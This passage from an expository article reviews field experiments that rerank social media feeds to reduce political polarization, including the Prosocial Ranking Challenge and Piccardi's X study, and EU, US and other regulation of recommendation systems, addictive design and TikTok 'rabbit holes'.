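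In this experiment, extreme articles moved up the list without being newer or more surprising than the rest. The list held the same articles throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a steady flow of new stories, as on Digg, would have pushed partisan ones down before they built up a lead.

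## Ranking for other goals: a six-month field experiment and the law

D'Ignazi and colleagues could choose their own ranking because they had built the site. Outsiders can't change the ranking on a real platform, but they can use a browser extension to rearrange posts before the user sees them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this method to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election.

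The researchers held a competition for ranking ideas, and academic judges picked three winners. The team added two of its own, partly funded by Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for scoring online comments. Whenever a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which usually replied within half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally.

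### Five ways to rearrange a feed

Engagement-based ranking adds up predicted actions no matter who takes them, so a post can reach the top because people on one political side love it. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose a language model rates how much Republicans and Democrats would value two posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. A partisan joke gets 5 from one party and 2 from the other, while a report on a flood gets 3 from both. Adding the ratings puts the joke ahead, 7 to 6, but taking the lower rating for each post puts the flood report ahead, 3 to 2. Community Notes uses a similar principle to decide which notes to show.

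The five rankings were:

- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others that a language model rated at least 3 out of 5 for both parties.
- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, according to Jigsaw's software.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
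- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict common beliefs about liberals and conservatives.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, matched to subjects the user had already seen, up to 15% of the feed.

Only Diverse Approval estimates what each side would think of a post. The two Uprank rankings score the writing itself, on the assumption that considerate writing appeals across party lines.

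### A small fall in polarization

Across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group (confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.05). The measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, rated from 0 to 100 degrees, with how comfortable they are having friends in each party. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

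Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. The change is also less than 4% of the average gap of 40 degrees. About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly a benefit than feeling warmer towards the other one. The 2020 experiments with Meta could detect changes down to about 0.03 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

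The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This measure included questions about whether they had recently learned something useful there or seen anything "bad for the world".

The table gives the results for each ranking. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and the last column gives the number of actions per day, such as likes and shares, on all three platforms. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

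| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.64† |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
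| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.55† |

Two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", each reduced polarization on their own. The experiment can't show that these two work better than the other three, because the differences among the five are within the margin of error. All five estimates point to lower polarization, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The researchers compared every ranking with the same control group, so a chance rise in that group's polarization would make all five seem to work.

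For the five rankings together, the paper reports that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The average participant spent only a few minutes a day on each site, so these are changes of roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. But the figures match, to within 0.001 minutes, the ones the paper gives for the two Uprank rankings alone. The other three rankings started about a month later, and the statistical method compares people only with others on the same timetable, so it probably had very few control users to compare with those three groups. A simple average of the five separate results gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

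Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the analysis covers only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers suspect that many people removed it because they were confused about when they would be paid. Everyone saw their ordinary feed for the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have driven these people away, but those who stayed may be unusual. About 62% of the sample leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though response rates were similar across the groups. The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones kept showing the ordinary feeds.

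### Surprising posts with a civic purpose

Challenging Stereotypes was the only one of the five rankings that relied on surprise. Its designers drew on research showing that Americans think the other party's supporters are more extreme, and more alike, than they are. A post that breaks the stereotype might correct this belief, especially if it comes from someone the reader already trusts, whom researchers call a "surprising validator".

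OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read posts from several hundred accounts, pages and forums and flagged the "ideologically surprising" ones. The examples in its instructions included a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration, and Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also screened out outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts. A further step used each participant's survey answers on political issues to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, or the reverse.

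This comes closer than most research on feeds to measuring surprise as a change in what a person believes. But most of the judgement was about a typical American's stereotypes, and an engineer who builds solar farms in Texas would learn nothing from the second example.

The estimated fall in polarization, 0.020 standard deviations, was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants reported worse experiences, yet they liked, shared and otherwise acted on posts about 11% more often. No other ranking produced a significant rise, so a platform that looked only at engagement would have judged this one the best of the five. People may have engaged more because they found the posts interesting but uncomfortable, or because they were arguing with them.

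The experiment can't show that surprise caused any of this, because the new posts mostly came from accounts that participants had not chosen to follow, and they displaced political posts that participants might have valued. Inserting equally political but unsurprising posts from the same sources would give a better comparison. A technical fault from 12 to 28 January, which overlapped with the final survey, also left the ranking with posts more than three days old.

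The results weakly suggest that participants came to think the other party more willing to use violence, the opposite of what the designers wanted, though that effect was not significant either. Add News, which kept to subjects people already followed, had an estimated effect on polarization about twice as large as that of Challenging Stereotypes. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that surprising people is a better way to reduce hostility.

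### Ten days on X

An earlier, shorter experiment found larger effects by targeting hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed X feeds for 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. The study lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

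The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them. They then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group. In the other, the extension added hostile posts that had appeared in other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23%, and people felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Oddly, a much smaller change in exposure had about as large an effect. The added posts may have affected people more strongly, but the margins of error are wide, and the true effect in either experiment could be close to zero.

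People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while using X. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Most participants said they had noticed no change in their feeds, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

Stray and colleagues cite Piccardi's 2.1 degrees alongside their own 1.5 as evidence that such results may be replicable, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 degrees is a change in feelings about the other party alone. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, and about half of that change comes from feelings about their own party. Part of the difference between the results probably comes from how much people used the platforms. Piccardi's participants had X open for an average of 44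 minutes a day, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. Participants in Stray's longer experiment averaged about three minutes a day on X.

The 2024 version of Piccardi's paper found no significant change in engagement, although people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group. The paper was later published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In that version, people who saw fewer hostile posts did spend slightly less time on X and give fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

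### Would a platform adopt one?

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform using these rankings for everyone would reduce polarization by more than their extension did. A platform could change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who became less polarized might also share less divisive material with their friends. Publishers and politicians would also have a reason to write differently, since Facebook's 2018 changes had apparently led some parties to make their messages more negative.

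A weakness of the last argument is that people can learn to satisfy the software without becoming more constructive. The researchers dropped one of Jigsaw's measures, for nuance, because it mostly picked up the length of comments. A platform that used it might have ranked long insults highly. No experiment with a few thousand volunteers can test how creators would respond, because creators write for audiences who still get the ordinary ranking.

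*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, presents the results as good news for business. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He suggests that X may have promoted infuriating posts so heavily that people welcomed a rest from them, though he calls this speculation, and the researchers say they do not know why X differed. The Diverse Approval ranking made no detectable difference on Facebook but cut time on X by about a sixth, which shows that the pattern depends on the ranking.

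A 7% fall in time spent on Facebook would be expensive for Meta, which gets much of its income from advertising. Zuckerberg had already declined to extend a change to reshares if it reduced engagement too much. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, Jason Burton, who led a 2026 experiment on how ranking affects people's beliefs, suggests that regulation may be necessary because platforms may avoid alternatives that threaten their business.

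Smaller networks face less of this pressure. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that would let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind. However, the people who choose such a feed may be the ones who need it least. The team also says that, before the experiment, it never tested its rankings with users to make them more pleasant.

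### Europe's rules on ranking

Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Platforms can comply by offering a chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts in a country. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend.

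A right to a different feed helps only people who use it, and most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had kept X's default feed. The option also has to be easy to find and keep. In October 2025, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling and to preserve that choice when they reopened the app.

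A feed without profiling may also have no better content. In the 2020 experiments, Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts and did not measurably reduce polarization. A bridging ranking could meet the same legal requirement if the platform drew its posts from a common pool, as Diverse Approval did. Challenging Stereotypes would have more difficulty meeting it, because part of it depends on knowing each person's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Estimating what will surprise someone requires information about what they believe.

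Articles 34 and 35 are broader, requiring the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to elections, civic discourse, children and people's mental well-being. Possible remedies include changing the recommendation system, but the Act does not prescribe any particular ranking. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

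### Endless novelty and endless repetition

In February 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under these rules, covering addictive design among other risks. It reached a preliminary finding on addictive design in February 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission argued that TikTok's endless scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive scrolling in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion unless it disables autoplay and infinite scroll.

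In November the European Commission raised almost the opposite concern about TikTok. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls these sequences of similar videos "rabbit holes" and is particularly worried about children and vulnerable adults.

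The two complaints are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. Every video in an endless feed can be new to the user while all of them deal with the same subject. The remedies also differ, since turning off endless scrolling limits how many new videos arrive, while breaking up a rabbit hole means showing people subjects they have watched less. WeChat's users were much less likely to click on such subjects, so a platform that showed more of them might lose engagement, at least at first.

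Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November case rests on TikTok's alleged failure to assess and reduce the risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed harmed a particular person. Dittmer (2026) describes other evidence of harm in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, citing Amnesty International's research on how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Such research can show what the feed recommends, but establishing how often it makes children's mental health worse would take an experiment that few people would consider ethical.

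None of these findings is final, and the companies can contest them. A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". According to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), a report by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the November finding was the fifth preliminary one against TikTok. The group complains that TikTok has so far faced no far-reaching consequences, although the Commission already has the power to intervene.

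On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that it would let people disable endless scrolling and other addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much to users. Her objection is plausible, since most people keep the default settings. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the rules could change considerably.

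### Laws elsewhere, and the free speech objection

Since 2022, China has required companies to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents. These laws target personalised recommendations, so a feed of posts from accounts the child follows would generally remain legal. Britain's Online Safety Act instead requires platforms to protect children from certain kinds of harmful content, including in their recommendations.

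American technology companies have responded to such laws mainly by invoking free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the California law, arguing that a company expresses itself by choosing and arranging posts, much as a newspaper editor does. Researchers who rearrange feeds have a related worry. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the Piccardi experiment, told Northeastern University that the team was careful not to remove any posts because of possible "censorship concerns".

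In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted part of the companies' argument. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed, but left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. On that reasoning, a company that adopted a bridging ranking would have a strong claim to protection, because it would be applying a view of which posts are worth reading. The same protection would probably limit a government's power to require such a ranking, while a ranking based purely on predicted clicks could be easier to regulate.
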